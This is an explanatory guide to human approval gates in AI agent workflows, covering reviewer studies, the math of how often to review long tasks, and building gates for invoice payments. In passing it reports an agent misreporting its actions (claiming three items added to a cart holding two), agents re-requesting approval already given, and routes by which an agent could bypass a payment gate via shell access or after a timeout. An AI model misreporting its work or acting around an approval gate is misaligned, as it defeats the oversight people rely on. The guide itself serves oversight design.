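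Reviewers can spot a missing or badly ordered step in a plan before anything runs, such as the invoice agent releasing payments before matching them to orders. They can't spot the missed credit at that stage, because the agent hasn't read the invoice yet. When reviewers approve individual actions, they can check details such as the amount and the bank account. They are less likely to notice omissions, since an invoice that the workflow never fetched produces no action to approve. In the finished batch, they can see that there are 180 payments instead of 200, or that two payments cover the same order, but they can easily miss a small error in one payment among the rest.

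*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the first two kinds of approval with 248 people and an agent that carried out everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions, some could do both, and some could do neither.

In one task, the plan combined two actions into one step, so the agent missed a transaction. Of the participants who could edit the plan, 10–13% got the right result, compared with none of those who couldn't. In another task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose a travel itinerary that didn't fit the request. Only 3–6% of participants got the right result when the agent acted alone, compared with 22–23% when they could correct its actions. The right kind of gate raised the success rate in both tasks, but most participants still missed the problem.

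Editing could also make a good plan worse. In a task where the original plan was perfect, the success rate was 89–95% without editing and 75–82% when people could edit the plan. Reviewer errors like this can make a gate do more harm than good.

A good plan did not guarantee a good result either. He et al. examined 717 cases with a high-quality plan, and 235 of them, about a third, ended wrongly. In almost half of those failures, the agent chose the right actions but got at least one detail wrong. Paying €2,040 instead of €1,840 is the same sort of mistake, and approving the plan would not prevent it.

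Reviewers of finished work rely heavily on whether something looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident.

Having all three kinds of approval doesn't remove the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent whose users could edit its plan, had to approve irreversible actions and received a summary with the final answer. In one session, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong, a reviewer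 who approves a payment needs the original invoice as well as the agent's explanation of how it read the invoice.

### How often workflows include a gate

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates that use language models in n8n, a platform for building automated workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. They classified 167 of the templates (2.78%) as having a human gate before an external action, such as sending an email or updating a database.

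This figure comes from analysing the workflows' files, not from watching them run. A program started at each block that uses a language model and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for an external action. If a human approval block was on the path, the path counted as human-mediated. One such path was enough for the whole workflow to count, even if other paths led straight to external actions. The 2.78% therefore doesn't show that every risky action in those 167 workflows passes through a gate, which would have to be proved separately.

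The figure could also understate human control. The program looked for explicit signs of approval, so it might miss a person who steps in outside the workflow. One template that Tang and colleagues describe writes replies to emails and saves them as drafts, so someone still has to press "send" even though the workflow has no approval block.

Of the 4,268 templates in which the program found a path from a language model to an external action, 3.9% had a human gate. That figure excludes 1,363 templates in which it found no such path and 372 in which it couldn't trace the model. Many of the ungated actions may be harmless, such as posting a summary to a team's chat, and would not need a gate. Public templates are often demonstrations, so companies may add gates when they adapt them for real work. The study is good evidence that gates are rare in published designs, but it doesn't measure how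 many are missing where they are needed.

One of the templates uses Claude to extract details from invoices, then ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. In ambiguous cases, the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't fully compare the extracted values with the original document, so an invoice with a missed credit could still pass without anyone seeing it.

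## Calculating how often to review a long task

How often a person should interrupt a long task to review it depends on how much of their time the reviews take and the risk that, between reviews, the agent will build hours of work on an early mistake.

The invoices are a poor example of this because they are largely independent, so if the agent misreads one, the other 199 are unaffected. Suppose instead that the company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent converts the customers first, then the orders, which refer to customers, and then calculates each customer's balance from the orders. While converting the customers, it merges two who have the same name. No error message appears, and the agent then attaches both customers' orders to one account and calculates a single balance. To fix this, the company has to go back to a checkpoint from before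 the merge and redo the work that followed.

The migration takes 2,000 minutes, about 33 hours, and the agent makes a silent error once every 400 minutes on average. With a single review at the end, the chance of finding no errors would be below 1% (*e*⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007). If any error meant starting over, the agent would need about 150 attempts.

### The interval for silent errors

Let *c* be the time a review takes, *m* the average work time between errors, and *T* the work time between reviews. Assume for now that errors occur at a steady average rate, that the reviewer catches all of them, and that the workflow saves a checkpoint after each successful review.

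Reviews add *c*/*T* minutes to each minute of work. Errors add *T*/*m*, because one occurs every *m* minutes on average and the agent then has to repeat the whole segment since the last checkpoint. The total overhead is therefore

*c*/*T* + *T*/*m*

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(*cm*)

If a review takes four minutes, the best interval is √(4 × 400) = 40 minutes. Over the whole migration, 50 reviews take 200 minutes and five errors waste 40 minutes each, another 200 in total, so the overhead is 20%.

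| Interval | Reviewing | Redoing work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 minutes | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 40 minutes | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 80 minutes | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 160 minutes | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

The overhead changes slowly near the best interval, so a rough estimate of *m* is good enough. A company that thinks errors are a quarter as common as they are will review every 80 minutes and have an overhead of 25% instead of 20%.

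The formula weights a minute of reviewing and a minute of repeated work equally. If a minute of the reviewer's time is worth five of the agent's, *c* becomes 20 and the interval rises to about 89 minutes.

### Why crashes allow a longer interval

Engineers who run supercomputers have a similar formula for how often to save a checkpoint in case a machine crashes. J. W. Young published it in 1974 and J. T. Daly later refined it:

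*T* = √(2*cm*)

In this version, *c* is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and *m* is the average time between crashes. With the same numbers as before, the interval would be about 57 minutes instead of 40.

*A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues) explains where the 2 comes from. A crash stops the work immediately and, on average, happens halfway through a segment, so it destroys only *T*/2 minutes of work and the overhead is *c*/*T* + *T*/(2*m*). After a silent error, the agent keeps working until the next review, so it has spent all *T* minutes by the time anyone finds out, no matter when in the segment the error happened.

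Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2018), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied silent errors in supercomputers, where a flipped bit can corrupt data without stopping the program. In one of their models, the system verifies its data before saving a checkpoint. With one verification per checkpoint, their equation for the wasted time leads to an interval of about √((*V* + *C*)*m*), where *V* is the time to verify and *C* the time to save. This is the same as √(*cm*) if *c* includes both. (Their equation for several verifications per checkpoint contains an extra factor of ½ that doesn't follow from their derivation, so it gives a different answer.)

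In their other model, errors surface on their own after a random delay, as when a customer complains about a wrong balance. The factor of 2 returns here. On average, the delay adds the same loss to every error however often the system saves its work, so it doesn't affect the best interval.

For a long task that can have both crashes and silent errors, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give a combined formula for the best interval, *T* = √(*c* / (1/(2*m*₁) + 1/*m*₂)), where *m*₁ is the average time between crashes and *m*₂ the average time between silent errors. If the migration also crashed every 400 minutes on average, the best interval would be about 33 minutes.

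### An exact version and a test on a recent model

The formula √(*cm*) ignores some smaller costs. When the agent repeats a segment, someone has to review it again, and the second attempt can go wrong too. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, include these costs and derive an exact optimum for a task made of equal steps:

*T* = ½ (√(*c*² + 4*c*/*β*) − *c*), where *β* = −ln(1 − *ε*)

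Here *ε* is the probability of an error in one step. If each minute of the migration is a step, *ε* is 1/400 and the best interval is about 38 minutes. The exact overhead is 21.6% at both 38 and 40 minutes, so using the simpler formula adds almost no overhead.

Zhao and colleagues tested their version of the formula on GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. Each calculation started from the previous answer, and the model got about 4.9% of them wrong. They set the cost of a check at 1, 4 or 16 times that of a calculation. The formula predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would have the lowest cost, and the measurements agreed in all three cases. This is a good test of the formula's arithmetic, but the checker was a program that never made a mistake and cost the same however much work it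 checked.

A person usually needs longer to review more work, and Zhao and colleagues show that this affects how often to check. If review time is purely proportional to the amount of work, it is best to check every step, because waiting saves no review time and puts more work at risk. Only the fixed part of the review time, such as opening the files and remembering what the task is about, justifies a long interval. If one of the four minutes is fixed and the other three are for reading 40 minutes of work, the best interval is about √(1 × 400) = 20 minutes, half as long as before.

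### A reviewer who misses some errors

So far we have assumed that the reviewer catches every error. The following extension to a reviewer who misses some errors is a rough approximation and doesn't come from any of these papers.

If a reviewer catches a share *d* of errors at each review, it takes 1/*d* reviews on average to catch one. By then the agent has done about *T*/*d* minutes of work since the last good checkpoint. The overhead becomes *c*/*T* + *T*/(*dm*), and the best interval is

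*T* = √(*cdm*)

With a detection rate of 50%, the migration needs a review about every 28 minutes, and the overhead rises from 20% to 28%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore review more often. Most of the extra overhead is unavoidable, though, since the total would be only slightly higher, at 30%, if the interval stayed at 40 minutes.

This approximation holds only if the workflow keeps older checkpoints. If the reviewer misses an error, the next checkpoint will contain it, so restoring that checkpoint won't remove it. With a detection rate of 50%, about 3% of errors survive five reviews, and a workflow that keeps only the last five checkpoints would have no copy from before those errors.

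Aupy and colleagues modelled a ten-day computation that kept its last three checkpoints and in which errors were detected after a random delay. When saving a checkpoint took ten minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes and the risk of losing every good copy was about 1 in 2,600. When saving took only one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes, so the three checkpoints covered a much shorter period and the risk rose to about one half. Keeping more checkpoints is one solution, but finding the last good one also takes time. Aupy and colleagues point out that a binary search speeds this up; for example, it needs only three checks to find the last good checkpoint among eight.

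The approximation also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the error. But a reviewer who doesn't realise that two customers share a name will probably overlook the merge again. Even if misses are independent, some errors can remain after the final review. With a 28-minute interval and a 50% detection rate, the finished migration would contain about 0.07 undetected errors on average, so it would have roughly a 7% chance of containing one. Equal spacing isn't necessarily best either, as Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note for imperfect automatic checks.

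### When the error rate changes

Agents may not make errors at a steady rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a person. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In later analyses, the failure rate seemed to fall during a task, and Ord concluded in 2026 that it probably isn't constant. If the rate does fall, reviews should become less frequent as the task goes on.

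However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the fall in the failure rate may come from mixing different tasks. If some tasks are hard and others easy, each with a constant failure rate, the agent fails at many of the hard ones early. The runs that continue are then mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate drops. A company with one long migration therefore can't infer from these averages that the last ten hours need fewer reviews than the first ten.

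Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that answered without first reasoning at length. Qwen3 stayed relatively accurate after 100 turns when it reasoned at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error rate always stays between two limits, the expected cost stays between the formula's results for those limits, even when errors influence one another.

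One option is to adjust the interval between reviews during the task. *Cadence* (2026), a system that supervises coding agents, starts with a short interval. Each time an inspection calls for only light advice, the system adds a fixed number of steps to the interval, up to a maximum. It returns to the original interval after serious trouble. A human reviewer could follow the same rule, but one who misses errors would think the reviews were clean and wait longer when they should be looking more closely.

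Another response is to check after particular events instead of after a set number of steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches on two benchmarks, with a large AI model doing the checking. Even the best of three fixed intervals cost substantially more per task than checks triggered by a learned signal, and on one benchmark it was also notably less accurate. In the migration, a sensible time to check would be when the customer table is complete, before any orders refer to it. A fixed maximum interval is still useful because a silent error may not set off any trigger.

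### Choosing the steps to check

If a task has a known list of steps, it's possible to calculate the best places to check it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model for this (they are a different group from the one that surveyed agent software). They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, including copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same pattern:

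1. **Confirm.** The person checks whether the current result is what they expected.
2. **Diagnose.** If it isn't, they go through the agent's steps in order until they find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what it did wrong.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it.

The agent keeps the correct steps before the mistake, so on average it repeats only about half of the segment, but the person has to spend time finding the mistake. If inspecting a step takes as long as redoing it, finding the mistake and redoing the work together take about as long as redoing the full segment, wherever the mistake is. The formula √(*cm*) therefore still roughly applies.

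#### The recurrence

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Zhou and colleagues write *T*[*i*, *j*] for the expected time from then until the whole task is finished correctly. (This *T* is a total time, not an interval.) Let *B*[*i*] be the smallest value of *T*[*i*, *j*] over all possible next checks. Then *T*[*i*, *j*] is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the result after step *j*
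- the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, multiplied by *B*[*j*]
- for each step *f* that could be the first wrong one, the probability that it is, multiplied by the time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *f*, correct step *f*, redo steps *f* to *j*, and continue from step *f* − 1, which takes *B*[*f* − 1].

The model leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, because it takes the same time under every schedule, and the correction time, because someone has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found. The model assumes that the user always judges correctly, and that once a step is wrong, every later result is wrong until the agent redoes it.

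Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step. No time remains after that step, so *B* is zero there. It then finds the best next check from the second-to-last step, uses that answer for the step before it, and continues to the start. This avoids comparing every possible schedule separately.

#### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps that succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

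If the user has verified step 4, the only remaining check is after step 5. That check takes one unit and has a 15% chance of revealing a mistake. If it does, the user spends one unit inspecting the mistake and one redoing the work, and is then back at step 4. So *B*[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *B*[4]), which gives about 1.53 units. From step 3, checking after step 4 takes 3.06 units in total, while waiting until step 5 takes 2.39, so it's better to wait.

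The published schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, but solving the recurrence with the same numbers shows that the best schedule has checks only after steps 2 and 5. From step 2, going straight to step 5 leads to 3.22 units, compared with 3.72 for stopping at step 3. The best schedule totals about 7.5 units, compared with 8.0 for the published schedule, 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The mistake in the example is small and doesn't undermine the method.

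An early check is useful because the first two steps are the least reliable. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a 16-step task with a cluster of four error-prone steps, and the model placed its checks closer together there. In the migration, the company could similarly review the conversion of a badly documented table more often than that of a simple list of countries.

### The experiment with 48 people

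Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised an agent in three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps.

Intermediate checks cut the average time to finish a task correctly from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference.

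Each check also took 38% less time on average when people checked more often, since they had fewer steps to consider. This supports the point that a review takes longer when there is more work to check, and that assuming a fixed review time makes the calculated interval too long.

Zhou and colleagues simulated the agent, deciding in advance how long each step would take and which step would be wrong, with errors based on those of real agents. This allowed a fair comparison of the two schedules, but it probably exaggerated the average saving, because the 13.54% appears to come only from trials that contained an error. At the step accuracies they used to calculate the schedules, between 87.5% and 93%, about a third of real runs would contain no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow those runs down. However, a single error per run understates the problem for a task like the migration,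 where the agent makes about five.

People were also less reliable than the model assumes. In the earlier study with real agents, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of those, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it.

### More reliable agents need fewer reviews

The success rates that Zhou and colleagues cite, 30% to 60% on long tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are already out of date. Their method still works with better agents, but it schedules fewer checks. For a 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step when each step is 70% reliable, and only one check at the end when each step is 99% reliable.

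GPT-6 Astra can already reach that level on some tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave it chains of 16 maths problems, each depending on the previous answer. When it worked through a whole chain in one go, it got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains, which corresponds to about 99.4% accuracy per problem. But the same model got 4.9% of steps wrong in the calculations with very large numbers. A company should therefore measure how often the model makes errors on the company's own task, for example by dividing the minutes of work reviewed by the number of errors found and allowing for errors that reviewers miss.

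In the square-root formula, the best review interval grows more slowly than the average time between errors. If that time rose tenfold, from 400 to 4,000 minutes, the best interval would rise from 40 to about 126 minutes and the overhead would fall from 20% to about 6%.

A tenfold rise may not take long. A forum post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were growing about tenfold a year, though it expected the pace to slow. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that a model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. This horizon can't simply replace *m* in the formula, because an agent may work much faster than the expert and the horizon counts obvious failures as well as silent ones.

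### Saving time and limiting harm

All of these formulas minimise time, and the only effect of an error they include is the time it takes to find it and repeat the work. That is reasonable if nobody uses the new database until the migration is finished. If sales staff are already using it, an error may lead them to send one customer's order history to another while the agent is still working.

The interval can account for harm that builds up while an error goes unnoticed. With a perfect reviewer, that time averages *T*/2 minutes. If each of those minutes does as much damage as losing *h* minutes of work, the best interval becomes √(*cm* / (1 + *h*/2)). With *h* = 6, the migration needs a review every 20 minutes instead of every 40.

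With an interval of 126 minutes, errors are ten times rarer than before, but each one goes unnoticed for about an hour on average instead of 20 minutes. Total harm may fall even as the worst single incident becomes more harmful.

Some harm happens all at once. If the agent's last action is to delete the old database, a review 20 minutes later is useless, however well the company has calculated the interval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes the same point about payments, messages and changes to records, where a check afterwards is too late to count as consent. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that future systems should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

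The deletion therefore needs its own hard gate, whatever the schedule for the rest of the migration. Even then, if the reviewer catches half the errors, there would be roughly a 7% chance that the new database contains one. Keeping the old database for a few months would let the company recover the original records if a customer complained.

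## Building a gate whose decision controls the action

Deleting an old database and releasing supplier payments both need a hard gate, and the reviewer's decision has to control the software that carries out the action. Otherwise a payment may go out after the reviewer rejects it, go out twice, or never go out even though the reviewer approved it.

### One payment through the gate

Take the invoice with the missed credit, for which the agent has drafted a payment of €2,040. A complete hard gate handles it in eight steps:

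1. The workflow proposes one exact action: pay €2,040 to this supplier's bank account for this invoice.
2. It saves a checkpoint, so that a restart during the night doesn't lose the proposal.
3. It notifies a reviewer and shows them the proposal next to the original invoice.
4. It waits without paying.
5. It receives the decision, then checks that the reviewer has the authority to make it and that it refers to this payment. Here, the reviewer has noticed the credit and changed the amount to €1,840.
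6. It rechecks the conditions for paying, such as whether a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand.
7. It sends the payment once.
8. It looks up the transfer at the bank to confirm that exactly one payment of €1,840 went out.

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the search and monitoring software company Elastic, recommends pausing immediately before the first step that increases impact. If the workflow pauses before it has gathered the evidence, the reviewer has little basis for a decision, and if it pauses after the action, the reviewer can only approve what has already happened.

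In OpenAI's library for building agents, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run stops and returns the tool's name and arguments. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the developer's program can store the paused run in a database and load it after the decision. It also suggests storing a version number with the run, because the developer may have changed the agent's prompts or tools by the time someone decides.

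An approval normally covers a single call, but an "always approve" option extends it to later calls. That saves clicks when an agent reads files. On the release step, using it for one payment would also approve every later payment in the run.

A reply also needs an identifier that links it to one proposal. In an example in *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, Inngest, a company that runs workflows for developers, builds the identifier from the task, the round of the agent's loop and the tool's name. If the agent tries to send two emails in the same round, both requests get the same identifier, and a second click on the first request could approve the second email.

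### What runs again after a pause

Some frameworks resume a paused program from a point before the line where it stopped. LangGraph restarts the whole node (the step that contains the pause), so LangChain warns developers that any code in the node before the pause will run a second time. If the node creates a draft payment in the accounting system and then pauses, there may be two drafts after the approval.

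Rerunning the code can also change the action after the reviewer has approved it. Suppose a node asks a model to read the invoice, pauses for approval, and then pays the amount the model found. After the approval, the model reads the invoice again and might find €2,040, although the reviewer saw €1,840. It's safer to have one node prepare and save the proposal, a second pause for approval, and a third pay the saved amount.

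A team that wanted its code to run only once before each review considered this kind of split in a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, and called it "ceremony forced by the runtime". The complaint is fair, but an extra node is worth adding to make sure the workflow pays the amount that someone approved.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, handles the problem differently in Code Mode, where an agent writes a short program that calls several tools. According to *How Code Mode works*, the program restarts from the beginning after an approval, but finished calls return their recorded results. Each call has a number, and its tool and arguments must match those previously used at that number. If the program puts the current time into a payment reference without recording it, the reference will differ on the second pass and the run will end with an error.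 The error is inconvenient, but it prevents the run from making a payment that differs from the approved one.

Temporal, a system that keeps long workflows running through crashes, rebuilds a paused workflow from a recorded history of events. Waiting uses no computing time, and Phillip writes in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* that it works the same way whether the wait lasts five seconds or five months.

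### Paying exactly once

Suppose the workflow sends the approved payment and the connection breaks before the bank's confirmation arrives. The workflow has no record of whether the bank made the transfer. Trying again could pay the supplier twice, and giving up could leave the supplier unpaid.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the workflow attaches to its request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the bank doesn't pay again. *Guarded Commits* proposes deriving the key from the approval record, so that every attempt under one approval has the same key. A key built from only the date would be too broad, because all 200 payments would share it and the bank would make only the first.

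This works only if the bank supports such keys. Phillip also recommends checking the outside system before acting, which here means searching for an existing payment for the invoice. That check alone is weaker protection, because a transfer already under way may not show up in the search.

The confirmation afterwards also needs care. In Elastic's example, a workflow simulates clearing a faulty cache and then immediately counts the error messages from the last five minutes. Nearly all of that period is before the fix, so the count could stay high even if a real fix had worked. The invoice workflow should look for the transfer itself after the bank has had time to process it.

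### Every route to the payment

Path coverage means that every route from the start of a workflow to the protected action passes through a suitable gate. If someone adds a branch for invoices due the same day and connects it directly to the release step, those invoices skip the gate. Tests with ordinary invoices won't reveal the problem because the gate still works for them.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can find such routes before anyone runs the workflow. The tool converts a workflow built in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK into a graph of steps and connections. To check path coverage, it removes all human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the protected tool, some route avoids every gate, and Agentproof reports that route. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000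 steps.

Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with some deliberate mistakes. Five had structural faults, such as an email draft that wasn't connected to the sending step, and ten had no human step.

The second result is a simpler measure than path coverage, since it doesn't show how many workflows had a gate that some route avoided. Not all ten needed a gate. Xavier and colleagues report one false alarm and 75% precision for this check, which implies that they considered three of the ten clear violations and six debatable.

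Agentproof identifies human steps in LangGraph by looking for words such as "human" in their names. It would miss a gate called "manager approval" and report a gap that doesn't exist, which takes someone a few minutes to check. More dangerously, it might count a step called "humanize text" as a gate and fail to report a real gap. Agentproof also treats every branch as possible, so it can report routes that no invoice would take.

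A gate must also be the right type for the action. A person who approves the wording of an email to a supplier hasn't approved a payment. *Guarded Commits* describes a validator that checks whether each route has a gate and whether that gate is the right type. The validator classified all 999 artificial plans correctly, including plans with a missing gate, the wrong type of gate, or a gate on only some routes. This shows that the algorithm works, but doesn't measure how often real workflows have these faults.

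An agent can sometimes reach the action by a route that isn't in the graph. If it can run shell commands on a machine that holds the bank credentials, it can pay a supplier without going through the release step. The design in *Guarded Commits* therefore gives the credentials only to the component that checks for an approval.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes approvals that apply across the whole run, so a tool that requires approval still pauses when a second agent calls it.

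### Rejected work must stop and approved work must finish

A workflow can have a gate on every route and still ignore the decisions people make there. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define two duties that a gate has to meet:

- **Rejected work must stop.** If a rejected action happens after the decision, the gate has failed, even if the system later reverses the action.
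- **Approved work must finish.** Every approved action must be complete within a set number of turns, provided that the approval still stands, the action is possible and any conditions hold.

At any moment, the remaining work is everything the latest decision authorises minus everything already confirmed as done. A gate has to ensure that the agent completes approved actions and doesn't take rejected ones. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since an agent could obey every rejection by never acting, or complete every approval by always acting.

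Deng and colleagues tested the duties in three layers: the model that requests an action, the framework that pauses and resumes the run, and the workflow that connects the decision to the action. They used simulated or intercepted services and judged the results by what changed or what the workflow tried to send, rather than by the agent's own report.

#### Models

GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 customer-service cases for an online shop, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None carried out a rejected action, but together they left seven of the 300 approvals unfinished. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol completed one approved action, then asked permission again for a second that the user had already approved. Some of the seven are debatable. In another case, the model stopped because an exchange involved a price difference, which is reasonable to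 ask about.

One possible fix is to show the model a running list of what the person has approved and what is already done. With this list, the three models completed all 450 approvals in a follow-up test. The evidence for the list is still weak, because GPT-6.1-Sol completed 142 of 150 runs on the same 30 tasks without it, and all eight failures came from three tasks. The improvement could be due to chance.

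#### Frameworks

After restoring paused runs, CrewAI failed to execute 336 of 672 approved actions, though it correctly executed none of the 672 rejected ones. The failures occurred after a pause at a router, which chooses the next branch, or at a join, where parallel branches meet. CrewAI kept the approval and the data but not the information that the approved step still had to run.

Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI so that it restored the record of unfinished branches and processed them. All 672 approved actions then ran. The earlier loss of exactly half probably reflects the mix of set-ups in the test, which reused 42 proposals many times, so it isn't an estimate of how often approvals fail in practice.

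In tests where two order cancellations were waiting for approval in parallel, Google ADK ran only one of them when a single reply approved both. This happened in all three tasks with all three models. Both cancellations ran when the approvals came in separate replies.

The immediate fix is to send separate replies. A lasting fix has to tie each approval to its own call. LangChain advises this for LangGraph, where developers can pair each reply with the ID of its request. A company that lets a reviewer approve 200 payments with one click should check that all 200 go out.

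#### Workflows

For the third layer, Deng and colleagues ran 59 public n8n workflows from the approval step onwards, once with Approve and once with Reject. They intercepted requests to outside services to prevent real effects. Four workflows carried out the protected action after Reject.

Three of the four sent a customer a response, queued a video for creation or published a social media post without checking the reviewer's answer. Each needs a condition that allows the action only if the reviewer approved it. The fourth had a separate branch for rejections, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

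All four workflows had a gate in the right place, so a check that only looked for gates would have passed them. They make up about 7% of the 59 workflows, but Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so the share among all n8n workflows may be quite different.

Deng and colleagues find the cause of a failure by looking for the first point where the run departs from the reviewer's decision. If the model never requested an approved action, the cause is the model or the information it received. If the model requested the action but it never started, the framework dropped the request. If the action ran after a rejection, the workflow probably mishandled the reviewer's answer.

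### Approvals that go stale

An approval can become wrong before the workflow acts on it. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated banking tools in Agno, another agent framework. A user approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Before the run resumed, another payment left too little money to meet that condition. The transfer still went ahead in all four cases with each of the three models.

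In a related test, the user canceled one transfer and approved a different one. The framework carried out the canceled transfer before it processed the cancellation, again in all four cases with each model. A system that lets users cancel an action has to cancel the pending approval directly, because a message such as "don't send that one" may be processed too late.

These cases were designed to cause trouble, so they don't show how often approvals go stale. But between a draft at 2 a.m. and an approval at 9 a.m., a supplier could send a credit note or a colleague could pay the invoice by hand. LangChain recommends rereading such outside information after a long pause, just before the action. If something relevant has changed, the workflow should send the reviewer a new proposal.

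Even then, another payment could go through between the check and the transfer. If a minimum balance is important, it's better for the bank to enforce it as part of the transfer. Giving each approval an expiry time is simpler but cruder, because it limits how much can change after the approval but doesn't detect changes.

### When nobody answers

While a payment waits at the gate overnight, the run can continue with work that doesn't depend on it, such as extracting and matching the other invoices. The run also needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes.

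| If the deadline passes | Main cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | A growing backlog and outdated evidence | Work with no due date |
| Reject | Late or missing work | Actions that are hard to undo |
| Ask someone else | More people's time, and possibly still no answer | Urgent actions that are hard to undo |
| Go ahead | Errors that a reviewer would have caught | Actions that are easy to undo |

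Tools differ in what they do by default when no reviewer responds. LangGraph waits indefinitely, as does the Elastic step that collects a reviewer's input, but Elastic's approval step fails after 24 hours. A GitHub job awaiting approval fails after 30 days. The wait step in n8n can resume automatically after a time limit, and unless the next step checks for an answer, the workflow then continues as if the reviewer had approved.

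#### The cost of each default

If the workflow goes ahead without an answer, the company pays for the errors that a reviewer would have caught. If 1% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch half of those, and each catch avoids an average loss of €1,600, going ahead costs an average of €8 per payment, or €1,600 for a night's batch. For an invoice due today with a €40 late fee, going ahead looks cheaper on average than waiting.

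That average assumes the usual mix of errors. If silence counts as approval, a fraudster only has to send a false invoice when the reviewer is likely to be away. A broken notification system would also let every payment through. Elastic advises against treating silence as approval, and IMDA similarly recommends denying by default. If a company is willing to let an action go ahead without an answer, it should use a soft gate, so that nobody later thinks a person approved the action.

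If the gate holds each payment until someone reviews it, no payment goes out unchecked, but a backlog can build up. If every payment needs a two-minute check and the reviewer misses three nights, they return to 600 payments, or 20 hours of work. Elastic recommends a list showing how old each pending decision is and who is responsible for it, because otherwise nobody may notice the backlog.

For payments, a sensible rule is to remind the reviewer, then ask someone else, and reject the payment only if neither answers. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an example with a reminder after four hours, a message to a manager after 24 hours, and a limit of seven days. The example in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels a risky action when the time limit expires.

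The deadline should account for working hours. With a 24-hour limit, a payment that reaches the gate on Saturday would expire on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The company would then pay late even though nobody had objected to the invoice.

#### Timeouts and late answers

A workflow should treat a timeout differently from a rejection. In one of Inngest's examples, the agent receives the same message in both cases: a human reviewer rejected the call, and the agent should choose a different approach. After a timeout, this message is false, and for a payment it could be dangerous because the agent might look for a route that has no gate. The workflow should instead tell the agent that nobody has answered and that it must leave the payment alone.

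A reviewer may also answer after the deadline. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, a late approval can't restart a run that has already ended, which prevents the workflow from paying on old evidence. The reviewer needs to know that the approval came too late, or they will assume that the supplier has been paid. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* recommends a message type that reports whether the workflow accepted the decision, since an ordinary signal doesn't confirm this.

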